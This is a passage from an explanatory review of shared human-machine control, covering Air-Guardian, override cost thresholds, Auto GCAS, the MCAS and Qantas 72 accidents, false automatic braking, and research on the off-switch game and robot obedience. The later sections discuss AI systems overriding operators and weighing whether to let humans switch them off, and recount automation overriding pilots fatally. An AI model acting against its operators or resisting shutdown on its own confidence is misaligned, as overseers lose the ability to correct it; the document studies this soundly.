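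The prior also affects how much control the system has at the start. Genua and colleagues begin with equal probabilities, so the person initially has full control. With a 90% prior for one of the six targets and 2% for each of the others, Ĥ would be 0.27 and the system would start with 73% of the control. With a 99% prior for one target and the rest spread evenly, it would start with 96%. Evidence for an exception first makes the probabilities more even, which usefully returns some control to the operator before the system starts to help with the new goal. But the operator would have to produce that evidence while a system with nearly full control was moving toward the expected target.

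There are fairly simple remedies. A designer could cap the prior at 90%, in which case the system in the table needs two more observations on an ordinary day and three fewer on an exceptional one. The system could use the habit to prepare a suggestion but base its share of control only on what the operator is doing now. It could also give much more weight to deliberate signals. If a right turn signal is 200 times as likely when the driver intends to turn right as when they don't, one signal raises the odds of that intention from 1:99 to about 2:1, despite a 99% habit of going another way.

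The calculation also works only if the observations are reasonably independent. A system that treats ten gaze measurements from the same half-second glance as ten separate pieces of evidence will become confident too quickly. Genua and colleagues reduce this risk by counting only stable fixations and smoothing the updates, so that noisy observations have less effect.

### Air-Guardian: dividing control by attention

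Air-Guardian compares where the pilot is looking with the part of the image that matters most to its own neural network, rather than using gaze to infer where the pilot wants to go. Yin, Chahine and colleagues developed it at MIT, partly with funding from the US Air Force and Boeing, and described it in *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* (2022). In 2023 the university announced it as a proactive co-pilot for distracted or overloaded pilots.

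The guardian is a neural network that learned to fly by imitating experts. It converts an image of the view ahead into control commands. A separate algorithm, VisualBackProp, works backwards through the network to estimate how much each pixel contributed to the command. Yin and colleagues treat the resulting saliency map as the network's attention, and they measure the pilot's attention with an eye tracker.

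The system reduces the saliency map to a single point, its weighted centre: d = Σwᵢxᵢ/Σwᵢ, where xᵢ is the position of a pixel and wᵢ its importance. The pilot flies as long as this point is close to where the pilot is looking, and the guardian takes over if the distance exceeds a threshold. (The paper's formula has the inequality the wrong way round, but the text describes the rule clearly.) The design allows for a weighted combination of the two commands, but in the simulator experiment control passed completely between pilot and guardian. This was therefore traded control, and the takeovers that Yin and colleagues call interventions were overrides.

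In the simulator, six people without training in the task flew a fixed-wing aircraft through a canyon, collecting stars and avoiding obstacles. Each flew ten rounds with the guardian and ten without. The guardian had learned from two hours of expert flying. With the guardian, the collision rate fell from 46% to 23%, and the average score, based mostly on collecting stars, rose from 0.31 to 0.49.

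Halving the collision rate is a large effect and unlikely to be chance. Yin and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0004. A standard comparison of the two rates, with 60 flights each, gives about 0.008, which is weaker but still fairly strong evidence. However, flights by the same six people are not fully independent.

It is much less clear that comparing attention caused the improvement, because the study didn't test the guardian flying alone or taking over at random moments for the same share of the time. If the network flew better than untrained people, almost any rule that gave it some control would have reduced collisions. Yin and colleagues chose untrained participants because the guardian was no better than a professional pilot, so the results offer little evidence about whether it would help professionals. They also tuned the threshold during the experiments to balance the pilot's control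 against overall performance, which may have made the results better than they would be with new pilots.

The second test used a real quadrotor drone, which six people flew towards a red camping chair. Each made eight flights with the guardian and eight without, from four starting points. This guardian had learned from about 100 expert demonstrations recorded in woods at different times of year. With the guardian, the average maximum speed fell from 1.56 to 1.10 (presumably metres per second), and the average maximum distance from the straight line to the chair fell from 1.03 to 0.86 (presumably metres). The difference in speed was highly significant (p = 0.0000016), but that in distance was borderline (p = 0.05).

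Yin and colleagues interpret slower, straighter flight as a lower risk of collision, which is plausible, but they didn't report collisions for this test. The figures also appear to come from flights in which the system used the saliency map of a second network, trained to imitate one human pilot, instead of measuring the pilot's gaze. The researchers tried real eye tracking separately in the field. The second network is the closest thing Air-Guardian has to a profile, but it represents how one pilot flew when the researchers recorded the data, and the system doesn't update it during use. Air-Guardian therefore reacts to present attention and does not learn a pilot's long-term habits.

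Attention is useful for dividing control because it can reveal a problem before the aircraft does anything unusual, whereas a boundary system has to wait until the aircraft is near a limit. But a difference in attention doesn't necessarily mean the pilot is wrong. The pilot may be looking at another aircraft that the network never learned to recognise, and Air-Guardian would then take control away from the only party that had seen the danger. A pilot can also look at the right place and still make a bad input. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't check the pilot's commands when its attention agrees with the pilot's, and propose adding safety limits. Their mathematical proof of safety doesn't solve this, because it assumes the guardian's own commands keep the aircraft safe.

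The pilot also needs to know whether the pilot or the system is in control. MIT News' *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation* reports feedback that an indicator such as a bar might make it clearer when the guardian takes control. Knowing this seems essential with a system that switches whenever the pilot's eyes move too far from a point the pilot can't see.

The project has continued, at least as a research programme. The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, a partnership between the US Department of the Air Force and MIT, describes Air Guardian under its project Guardian Autonomy for Safe Decision Making. In June 2026 a Forbes article presented Air Guardian as a model for virtual co-pilots, but the results summarised in MIT News' *Virtual Co-Pilots And Beyond* are from the original tests.

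Other recent projects help the operator without taking control. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, used eye tracking in a simulated drone control station to direct the operator's attention to things they might have missed. Stanford Report's *Stanford researchers, Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (2026) describes a trial, conducted with the US Air Force Test Pilot School, of an AI system that helps pilots diagnose problems in an emergency. A prompt is probably better than a takeover when the system can't distinguish a distracted pilot from one who has noticed something important, because a mistaken takeover could prevent the pilot from avoiding a collision, while a mistaken prompt only takes a glance to check.

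## Deciding when the system may override the operator

An override takes a decision away from the operator, if only for a few seconds, whereas a prompt leaves it with them. Much of the evidence on when overriding is worthwhile comes from automatic ground collision avoidance systems in aircraft, which are fixed and treat every pilot alike. An adaptive co-pilot also has a profile of its operator. The theory supports letting it override more often as the profile improves, but only if the system's confidence in the profile is justified.

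### The cost threshold

A system can make two mistakes. It can override needlessly, at a cost C_false, or fail to override when it should have, at a cost C_miss. Let p be the probability that harm will follow if the system does nothing. Overriding then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Overriding is the cheaper choice when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

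which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a needless override and a missed one are equally bad, the system should override when harm is more likely than not. If a missed override is 100 times as bad as a needless one, the threshold is a 1/101 chance of harm, or about 1%. The system should then override even when there is a 98% chance that nothing bad would have happened.

The probability p already accounts for the operator's own chance of avoiding the harm. When a car approaches a wall at speed, p is low if the driver is alert and about to brake, and high if the driver is asleep.

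This version of the rule assumes that an override always works. If an override prevents the harm only with probability s, the threshold becomes C_false / (C_false + s × C_miss). With C_false = 1, C_miss = 100 and s = 0.5, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. An unreliable override is therefore still worth attempting when the probability of harm is quite low, as long as the attempt doesn't create a new danger.

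### What the threshold leaves out

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p, and small probabilities are difficult to estimate. Suppose a system assigns a 2% probability of harm to 1,000 situations in which the true probability is 0.1%. If a needless override counts as a loss of 1 and an accident as a loss of 100, the system overrides every time. It prevents about one accident, avoiding a loss of 100, but makes about 999 needless overrides, for a total loss of 999.

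Such an error is hard to discover. Even if the true probability were 1%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no harm in 300 such situations. Also, when the system overrides the operator, nobody finds out what the operator would have done. Engineers can avoid this problem by running the software on recordings of journeys in which it had no control.

The rule also treats each decision separately, but operators remember needless overrides and may switch the system off. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, cite earlier findings that pilots quickly tuned out ground-proximity warnings, or disabled the system, because of frequent false alarms. If a sensitive system prevented 98% of accidents when on, but 40% of pilots switched it off, it would prevent about 59% of accidents overall. A less sensitive system that prevented 90% when on, and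 that 95% of pilots left on, would prevent about 86%.

A designer could in principle include this effect in C_false by counting every accident that happens because an annoyed operator switched the system off, but nobody knows in advance how much this would add. The developers of the main system for fighter aircraft ranked their requirements instead.

### Auto GCAS and its ranked requirements

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. It is mainly meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites US Air Force statistics that such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA.

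Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student pilot losing consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g (eight times the force of gravity). The F-16 fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds while the instructor repeatedly called for the student to recover. With less than four seconds left before impact, the aircraft rolled upright and began a 5 g climb. The instructor didn't know whether the pilot or the system had recovered the aircraft until they watched the recording after the mission.

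The system predicts the aircraft's path from its position and altitude and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot. If the pilot doesn't act, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up, and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path.

According to Airman Magazine, the system has three requirements, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft go out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
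2. Do not interfere. It must let pilots fly low, attack targets on the ground, manoeuvre in combat and fly in close formation, and must act only when this is necessary to prevent a collision with the ground.
3. Prevent collisions. It must automatically steer the aircraft away from the ground.

Whitcomb and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, explicitly give preventing nuisance a higher priority than recovering the aircraft, even though recovery is the system's purpose. One crash is still worse than one needless pull-up, but the system could interfere on any flight, and very few flights need a rescue. It also can't rescue a pilot who has switched it off. Fighter pilots have particular reasons to fly close to the ground, and an unexpected climb could ruin an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire. In *Trust-Based Analysis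 of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed test pilots and likewise linked trust in the system to an absence of nuisance.

Putting "do no harm" first is harder to justify by counting lives alone. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, propose a way to certify similar systems for light aircraft, in a report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored. They measure the overall effect on safety with a risk ratio:

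risk ratio = risk of collision with the system / risk of collision without it

The numerator of the risk ratio includes collisions the system isn't designed to prevent, those it tries and fails to prevent, and those it causes. Suppose there would be 100 collisions without the system. With it, there are five that it isn't designed to prevent, two that it fails to prevent and one that it causes, so the risk ratio is 8/100, or 0.08. The ratio gives a collision the system causes the same weight as one it fails to prevent.

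LeClair and colleagues nevertheless want a stricter limit on collisions the system causes, because a pilot killed by a wrong activation might otherwise have landed safely, while a pilot whose rescue fails was already in serious danger. They also warn that flawed safety systems could erode public trust. Accidents caused by wrong overrides show that this concern is realistic. It seems right to hold a system to a higher standard when it creates a danger than when it fails to remove one.

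The distinction also affects how engineers classify mistakes. In a nuisance activation, the system works as designed but acts unnecessarily, for example a few seconds too early. An erroneous activation comes from a fault, such as a mistake in the terrain map. LeClair and colleagues class a nuisance activation as a minor failure because they assume the pilot doesn't need to act quickly to stay safe. They class an erroneous activation as major, or as hazardous if it could lead to a collision, for instance at low altitude in cloud.

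### Available reaction time

The cost threshold compares overriding now with never overriding, but the system can often wait, and waiting shows which pilots need help. Available reaction time is how long a recovery can be delayed and still avoid the collision. When there is plenty of time left, a pilot flying towards a hill may be planning to turn later.

Suppose that 1,000 aircraft are flying towards terrain with ten seconds of available reaction time, and that 20 of the pilots won't recover by themselves. The probability of harm is 2%, so with a penalty of 1 for a needless override and 100 for harm, the rule favours overriding immediately. If every override works, the total penalty is 980, because 980 of the overrides are needless. Doing nothing would bring a total penalty of 2,000.

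Now suppose the system waits until two seconds are left. By then, 975 pilots have turned away, and five of the remaining 25 are about to. The system overrides all 25, and one of the 20 necessary recoveries fails because it started late. The needless overrides count for 5 and the crash for 100, so the total is 105, much less than 980. Waiting is therefore worthwhile until the growing risk of a failed recovery outweighs the benefit of avoiding needless overrides.

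LeClair and colleagues report that US Air Force flight test teams treat having more than 8 seconds left as routine, less than 4 seconds as medium risk and less than 2.5 seconds as high risk. Below 1.5 seconds, the teams require a well-tested and trusted automatic recovery system. Nobody has statistically validated the crash probabilities behind these categories, and the figures apply to trained crews who are expecting the manoeuvre. For an unaware or disoriented civilian pilot, LeClair and colleagues consider it acceptable for the system to activate with about 4 to 10 seconds left.

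Light aircraft also have to start their recovery earlier. A fighter can pull 5 g, but LeClair and colleagues note that certified civilian autopilots generally command less than 2 g. A gentle recovery needs more room, so the autopilot may have to act while the pilot could still escape by pulling harder. The pilot will probably think some of these activations are needless, even if a later automatic recovery would have failed.

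NASA's version for light aircraft, described by Hook and colleagues, partly makes up for this by continuously predicting three recoveries: a climbing turn to the left, a straight climb and a climbing turn to the right. It activates only when the last recovery that is still safe is about to become unsafe. An aircraft flying towards a ridge with open space to its right can therefore continue much longer before the system takes over than one in a narrow valley.

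LeClair and colleagues also propose a minimum standard for the rescue itself. At the moment the system takes over, it should be less likely than an average pilot to hit the terrain. This comparison is sensible, but their formal version is weaker, requiring only that the system's probability of success exceed the pilot's probability of a crash. If 30% of pilots would crash, a system that succeeded 40% of the time would meet this requirement, even though it would crash twice as often as the pilots.

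### The pilot's power to cancel

The test team for an early version of Auto GCAS let pilots intervene at any time, because pilots insisted on final authority. According to an entry on Auto GCAS published by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, testing changed their minds. Even a slight movement of the stick in the wrong direction could take the aircraft below its minimum altitude. An input lasting 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet during a recovery.

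The later design ignores the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery, but lets the pilot pull up harder, within aerodynamic limits. The pilot can cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

This is a good compromise because it distinguishes the pilot's inputs by their likely meaning. A small sideways movement could come from a pilot who is disoriented or thrown around the cockpit, while pressing a dedicated switch is much more likely to be deliberate. A pilot who suddenly sees the ground will probably pull back, which helps the recovery. The design also avoids the accidental takeovers that a firm-grip rule could cause.

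A deliberate cancellation can still be wrong. A disoriented pilot may press the switch because they are convinced that the aircraft is climbing when it is diving. Removing the switch would prevent this error, but the pilot would then be unable to cancel an override caused by a faulty terrain map or sensor. LeClair and colleagues require a way to disconnect the system in light aircraft too, because of nuisance and erroneous activations.

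### The record in fighter aircraft

Lockheed Martin gives the highest available count of Auto GCAS saves, crediting the system with 12 since it entered service in late 2014, involving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it is older. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. The F-35 now has the system too, and Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the Navy would begin installing it on two more types of aircraft.

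This is strong evidence that the system saves lives. It takes some judgement to decide whether a pilot would have crashed without it, but there is little doubt in cases like the unconscious student's. The recovery also appears reliable. Airman Magazine reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. If these were independent trials, a failure rate above about 0.2% would be unlikely. However, testers deliberately set up dangerous situations, so the figure does not measure how often the system would interfere with an ordinary flight.

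None of these counts includes unnecessary activations in service. Without that number, we can't calculate what proportion of activations were necessary or check how well the system meets its second requirement.

According to Airman Magazine, the Air Force stopped work on Auto GCAS in the 1990s because of data on crashes caused by disorientation. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the study he had received didn't include the number of hours flown, so he obtained that figure and calculated accident rates. These showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots were incapacitated or reacted too slowly, which was the problem Auto GCAS could solve.

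### A light-aircraft version: good protection, frequent nuisance

Hook and colleagues at the University of Tulsa evaluated NASA's version for the FAA, using the Cessna 172, a common light aircraft. They tested protection and nuisance separately.

To measure protection, the researchers simulated 64,493 random situations over about 2,500 square miles of southern California. They varied the aircraft's position, speed, bank angle and heading, as well as the wind. One autopilot flew the aircraft towards the ground, and when the system activated, a second autopilot flew the recovery. The system activated 49,804 times, and 771 of these activations ended in a crash, which gives a protection rate of 98.45%. Many of these crashes occurred at very low speed or in steep mountains. Climbing turns to the left succeeded slightly less often (96.61%) than those to the right (98.78%), probably because the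 system predicted left turns less accurately.

The result shows that even a light aircraft with a gentle autopilot can usually escape. But every simulated aircraft carried a single 180-pound pilot and a moderate amount of fuel. In a separate test, Hook and colleagues found that the system had difficulty predicting the path of heavier aircraft, so protection might be worse with passengers and full tanks. They also tuned the predictions to match the simulated autopilot, and a real aircraft may not match them as well.

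The nuisance test used position data that Cessna 172s broadcast around Van Nuys airport, near Los Angeles, from January to April 2021. The researchers reconstructed missing information such as bank angle and ran the software on 8,241 recorded flights, totalling 3,377 hours. The system would have activated at least once in 34.05% of the flights and 6,757 times in all, or about twice per flight hour, although none of the flights ended in a collision.

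Most of these activations occurred near runways, often while pilots were practising repeated landings. An aircraft about to land flies towards the ground, so without information about the pilot's intention, the system can easily misclassify a landing as a crash. The software already ignored activations within a rectangle around each known runway. In the March data, this reduced activations from 3,482 to 1,819, but many of the rest occurred just outside the rectangle. A larger rectangle would remove more of them but would also leave the pilot unprotected in a larger area near the ground.

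The 34% figure may somewhat overstate the problem. Some position data were wrong, the reconstruction ignored wind, and a few activations during emergency-landing practice were arguably justified. Training flights with many landings are also a hard test. Even after moderate corrections, though, there would be far more activations than most pilots would tolerate. The system also seemed to act too early in the simulations, since most recoveries cleared the ground by more than the 50-foot margin it was designed to keep. Hook and colleagues conclude that it may be worth giving up some protection to reduce nuisance activations.

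LeClair and colleagues got better results with a different version of the NASA software. They report low nuisance in 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours, including low-level flight and operations near airports, though they also found critical deficiencies in the software. They give no activation rate. Even zero needless activations in 61 hours would show only that the rate is probably below about one per 20 hours. Their goal for cruising flight over mountains is one per 1,000 hours, so a test of this length can't show whether a system meets it.

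### Why rare accidents make most activations needless

The Tulsa researchers deliberately brought simulated aircraft close to the ground, and the system activated in about 77% of the simulations. Real pilots are very rarely about to hit the ground, so even a system that provides excellent protection can be wrong nearly every time it activates.

LeClair and colleagues cite an FAA baseline of 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, or about ten per million, from all causes in general aviation, which is mainly private flying and training. The FAA's *2025 General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) lists controlled flight into terrain fourth among the causes for 2014 to 2023. For illustration, assume that one flight per million hours would hit terrain without the system, and that the system always activates on such flights.

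| Needless activations per hour | Needless activations per million hours | Chance that an activation is necessary | Break-even cost ratio (C_miss to C_false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Hook and colleagues' recorded flights) | 2,000,000 | 0.00005% | 2,000,000 to 1 |
| 0.1 (LeClair and colleagues' limit for continuous low flight in mountains) | 100,000 | 0.001% | 100,000 to 1 |
| 0.001 (LeClair and colleagues' goal for cruising over mountains) | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 to 1 |
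| 0.0001 | 100 | 1% | 100 to 1 |

The last column shows how many times worse a crash must be than a needless activation for the system to be worth having. If a crash is 100 times worse, the system is worth having only if it activates needlessly no more than once per 10,000 hours. A fatal crash is probably more than 100 times worse than a brief climb in cruising flight, which does little harm, and a ratio of 1,000 seems easy to justify. A ratio of two million is much harder to justify, particularly if many of the activations interrupt a landing, when an unexpected climb can be dangerous.

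These figures are averages over all flying. Low flight in mountains is more dangerous than the average hour, so the second row is probably too pessimistic for pilots who do it. For most other pilots, the accident rate has been falling. Viola (2026) told a US Senate subcommittee that displays showing pilots the surrounding terrain had reduced the rate of fatal accidents of this kind in general aviation by about 80%. If the true rate falls to a fifth, the break-even ratios in the table become five times higher, so automatic overrides are harder to justify when simpler technology has already reduced accidents.

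The same arithmetic helps explain why a system that works well in fighters may be unsuitable for light aircraft. There are more accidents to prevent in fighters, because their pilots deliberately dive towards the ground and can lose consciousness in hard turns. Fighters can also start to recover later than light aircraft can.

### Whether a better profile justifies more overriding

Auto GCAS doesn't need to learn what its pilot wants, because almost every pilot wants to avoid hitting the ground. An adaptive co-pilot could use its profile of the operator in less obvious cases, such as when a driver leaves the usual route or brakes harder than usual. If it has learned the driver's habits well, perhaps it should sometimes follow the profile over what the driver is doing now.

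*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this problem with a simple model. A robot is considering an action but is uncertain of U, the action's value to a human. It can act without giving the human a chance to stop it, propose the action and wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human.

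If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. The robot has a reason to accept being switched off because it can learn something about U from the human's decision.

This reason becomes weaker if the human makes mistakes. When the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

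Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and E[π′(U)] is the average rate at which this probability rises with U. P(correction) is the probability that the human reverses the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions depend strongly on the action's true value. The second is the robot's expected loss if the human's corrections were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

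A simpler example applies this to a co-pilot. Suppose an action is worth +1 if good and −1 if bad, and the operator judges it correctly 90% of the time. Let q be the system's probability that the action is good.

- Acting alone is worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.
- Deferring is worth 0.9q − 0.1(1 − q) = q − 0.1, because the operator allows 90% of good actions and mistakenly allows 10% of bad ones.

When the system is 60% confident, acting alone yields 0.20 and deferring yields 0.50. At 95%, acting alone yields 0.90 and deferring yields 0.85. The two are equal at 90%, which is also the operator's accuracy. For any operator accuracy above 50%, the system does better by acting alone only if it is more likely to be right than the operator.

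So a better profile can justify more overriding, but only if the system's confidence is accurate. If the system is 95% confident when the true figure is 60%, it acts alone, which is worth 0.20, instead of choosing an option worth 0.50. That error loses 0.30, while acting alone gains only 0.05 when the 95% figure is correct. If these are the only two possibilities, the 95% figure must be correct more than six times out of seven for acting alone to be better on average.

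Suppose the system takes the operator's objection into account before acting, and an objection is nine times as likely if the action is bad as if it is good. If the system is 95% confident that the action is good, the objection lowers the odds from 19 to 1 to about 2 to 1, and the system still goes ahead. If the true probability is only 60%, the odds after the objection are 1 to 6, and the operator is very probably right. A second, independent objection would lower even the overconfident system's odds to about 1 to 4, and it would give way. Repeated objections from the same person aren't fully independent, but this is still a good reason to let a persistent operator win, as the ILSA robot arm does when its user keeps pushing.

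Later work supports the emphasis on uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, because the original assumptions about both are often unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. Uncertainty doesn't guarantee this, however, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much of it makes a robot ineffective.

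### How learning reduces obedience

The off-switch game covers a single decision, but a co-pilot learns from many. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. The robot uses the orders to infer what the person wants, then either obeys the latest order or does something it expects the person to value more.

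They prove that, with a correct model of the person, the best robot of this kind does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and strictly better unless the person never makes mistakes. In simulations with ten possible actions, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were actually best. When people made more mistakes, the robot took longer to learn what they wanted but eventually gained more by disobeying.

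One objection is that no real system has a correct model. Milli and colleagues found that when the robot's model omits something the person cares about, the robot obeys less than it should. For example, a car might model its driver's preferred speed in terms of journey time and comfort, but leave out the fragile cargo in the back. When the driver asks it to go unusually slowly, the car treats the request as a mistake. The more firmly it has learned the driver's normal speed, the more confidently it will make this error.

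Including irrelevant factors in a robot's model is safer than leaving out relevant ones. The robot obeys more than necessary, but in a study by Milli and colleagues it still did better than one that always obeyed. They therefore recommend models that are too complex over ones that are too simple. They also suggest a way to detect missing factors. With one of the learning methods they study, which chooses whichever preferences make the person's orders most likely, a robot should nearly always follow the first order. If it would have disobeyed that order, its model is probably missing something, and it should go back to obeying.

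Overall, they recommend that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. This advice especially suits adaptive co-pilots, whose profiles can record habits as preferences and include behaviour that the system itself encouraged. More data of the same kind will increase the system's confidence without correcting these errors.

The example with the 90% accurate operator also suggests that impaired judgement is a better reason for overriding. If the operator is so disoriented that their judgement is no better than a coin toss, deferring when the system is 60% confident yields 0.1, compared with 0.2 for acting alone. The system knows no more about the operator's wishes than before, but the operator has become less able to act on them. A reactive system that detects unconsciousness may therefore have a better case for overriding than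 a learning system with years of data on an alert operator.

A profile could still help reduce nuisance overrides. If a pilot often flies close to a particular ridge and always turns away late, the system could learn to wait. But if that pilot faints, the approach may look exactly the same. The profile should therefore never delay an override beyond the last moment when recovery is still possible. Auto GCAS already waits until nearly that moment for every pilot, so learning the pilot's habits would add very little in this case.

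## Preventing wrong overrides and giving control back

Auto GCAS has a good record partly because its terrain map and position data are nearly always right. Other systems have taken control because of false data, and in the worst cases everyone on board died. None of the systems described below learned from its operator, so they can't show how personalisation affects safety. They do show what happens when a machine has the authority to act on false information, and a learned operator profile can also be false.

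### MCAS and the 737 MAX accidents

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX so that the plane would handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. The software used the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. When the reading was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

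On 29 October 2018, a recently installed sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave readings about 21 degrees too high. According to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), MCAS relied on this sensor alone, and Boeing had not disclosed MCAS to pilots. The aircraft was not close to a stall, but the sensor's readings indicated that it was.

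Each activation could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds, roughly half of its nose-down range. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. It activated more than 20 times over roughly six minutes. The captain mostly undid the full movement, but the first officer, who then took over, made shorter corrections. The crash killed all 189 people on board. If a pilot undoes only 1.5 of every 2.5 degrees, the tail is 4 degrees out of position after four rounds, so a pilot who corrects in the right direction but not far enough will eventually lose control.

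The pilots had many warnings, but none identified MCAS as the cause. The captain's control column shook to signal a stall, and warning flags for speed and altitude appeared on the displays (Code7700, *Lion Air 610*). The remedy was to use two switches that cut power to the electric trim, the motor that moves the tail. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew with the same fault had used these switches and continued to their destination, with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit. But their defect report was incomplete, and KNKT found that nobody had fixed the fault before the next flight. KNKT listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*).

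On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar false reading, killing 157 people. By then Boeing had reminded pilots of the cutout switches, and according to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the first officer called for them about 35 seconds after MCAS first activated. But the switches also disabled the electric trim, which the pilots needed to move the tail back. They had only a hand wheel left, and they couldn't turn it against the force of the air. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the high speed made the wheel harder to turn. The electric trim later came back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed less than four minutes after the first activation.

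Boeing then redesigned MCAS so that it turns on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter with the control column. The first change alone would have kept MCAS inactive on both flights, because the other sensor was working each time.

### Qantas Flight 72

Comparing sensors doesn't always prevent a wrong override, as an accident ten years before the Lion Air crash showed. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three separate air data units began sending false values in short spikes. Two minutes later, the flight computers responded to false angle-of-attack readings by pushing the nose down, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report.

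The computers were designed to reject such spikes by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds after detecting one. But if another spike was present at the end of that period, the false value could get through. The bureau knew of no other case in which this flaw had pushed the nose down, in over 28 million flight hours on this type of aircraft and its sister model. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm.

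During the two minutes before the dive, the pilots received fault messages and contradictory warnings of stalling and flying too fast. They had no warning that the aircraft was about to dive, and no dedicated switch to turn off the protection that caused it. The captain pulled back on the sidestick, at first without effect, but regained control within seconds. A second, smaller dive followed about three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. The ATSB found that at least 60 had been sitting without a seat belt when the first dive began, and that they had more and worse injuries than those who wore one.

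The pilots had almost no chance to prevent the injuries, but they could recover without diagnosing the fault because the false command was brief and the aircraft then responded to their controls again. The Lion Air pilots had several minutes, but they could not stop the interference without a correct diagnosis.

### False braking in cars and trucks

Automatic emergency braking is the most common system that can act against a driver. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that manufacturers now fit it to nearly all new US vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds. When the system brakes unnecessarily, the software has usually classified something harmless as an obstacle, and the driver feels the car slow sharply on an apparently clear road. In many cars, pressing the accelerator firmly cancels the braking, but the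 driver has to realise within a second or so that the braking is a mistake.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has opened two investigations into automatic emergency braking. Its *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) covers an estimated 295,125 Hondas, with 475 reports of possible false braking. Three of those reports involve an alleged crash and two an alleged injury. Its *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers about 250,000 Daimler trucks, with 347 reports, of which 24 involve a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. The truck investigation was still open in April 2026, when NHTSA sent Daimler *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026).

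This is about one report per 620 cars and one per 720 trucks. The true number of false activations is probably much higher, because most drivers who feel a brief jolt won't write to a regulator. But the reports are allegations, and some of the activations may have been justified. About 7% of the truck reports involve a crash, compared with 0.6% of the Honda reports. Trucks may be more dangerous when they brake suddenly, but their owners may also be less likely to report an activation that caused no damage.

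Daimler told the agency that the vast majority of false activations are very short and slow the truck by five miles per hour. This would make most of them fairly harmless to traffic behind. If the following driver brakes equally hard but T seconds later, the gap between the vehicles shrinks by

lost gap = speed lost × T

If the driver behind brakes 1.5 seconds after the car in front, a false braking that removes 5 mph (2.2 m/s) shortens the gap by about 3.4 m. A false stop from 100 km/h would shorten it by 42 m, which is more than many drivers leave. Limiting how much the system may slow the car before it confirms the obstacle would therefore prevent most of the danger, but it would also weaken the braking when the obstacle is real.

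NHTSA also found that one braking system, OnGuard, had a significantly lower claim rate than the others on the same truck models and model years. This suggests that better design can reduce false braking, though OnGuard may also brake less often when braking is needed, which the claim rate doesn't measure.

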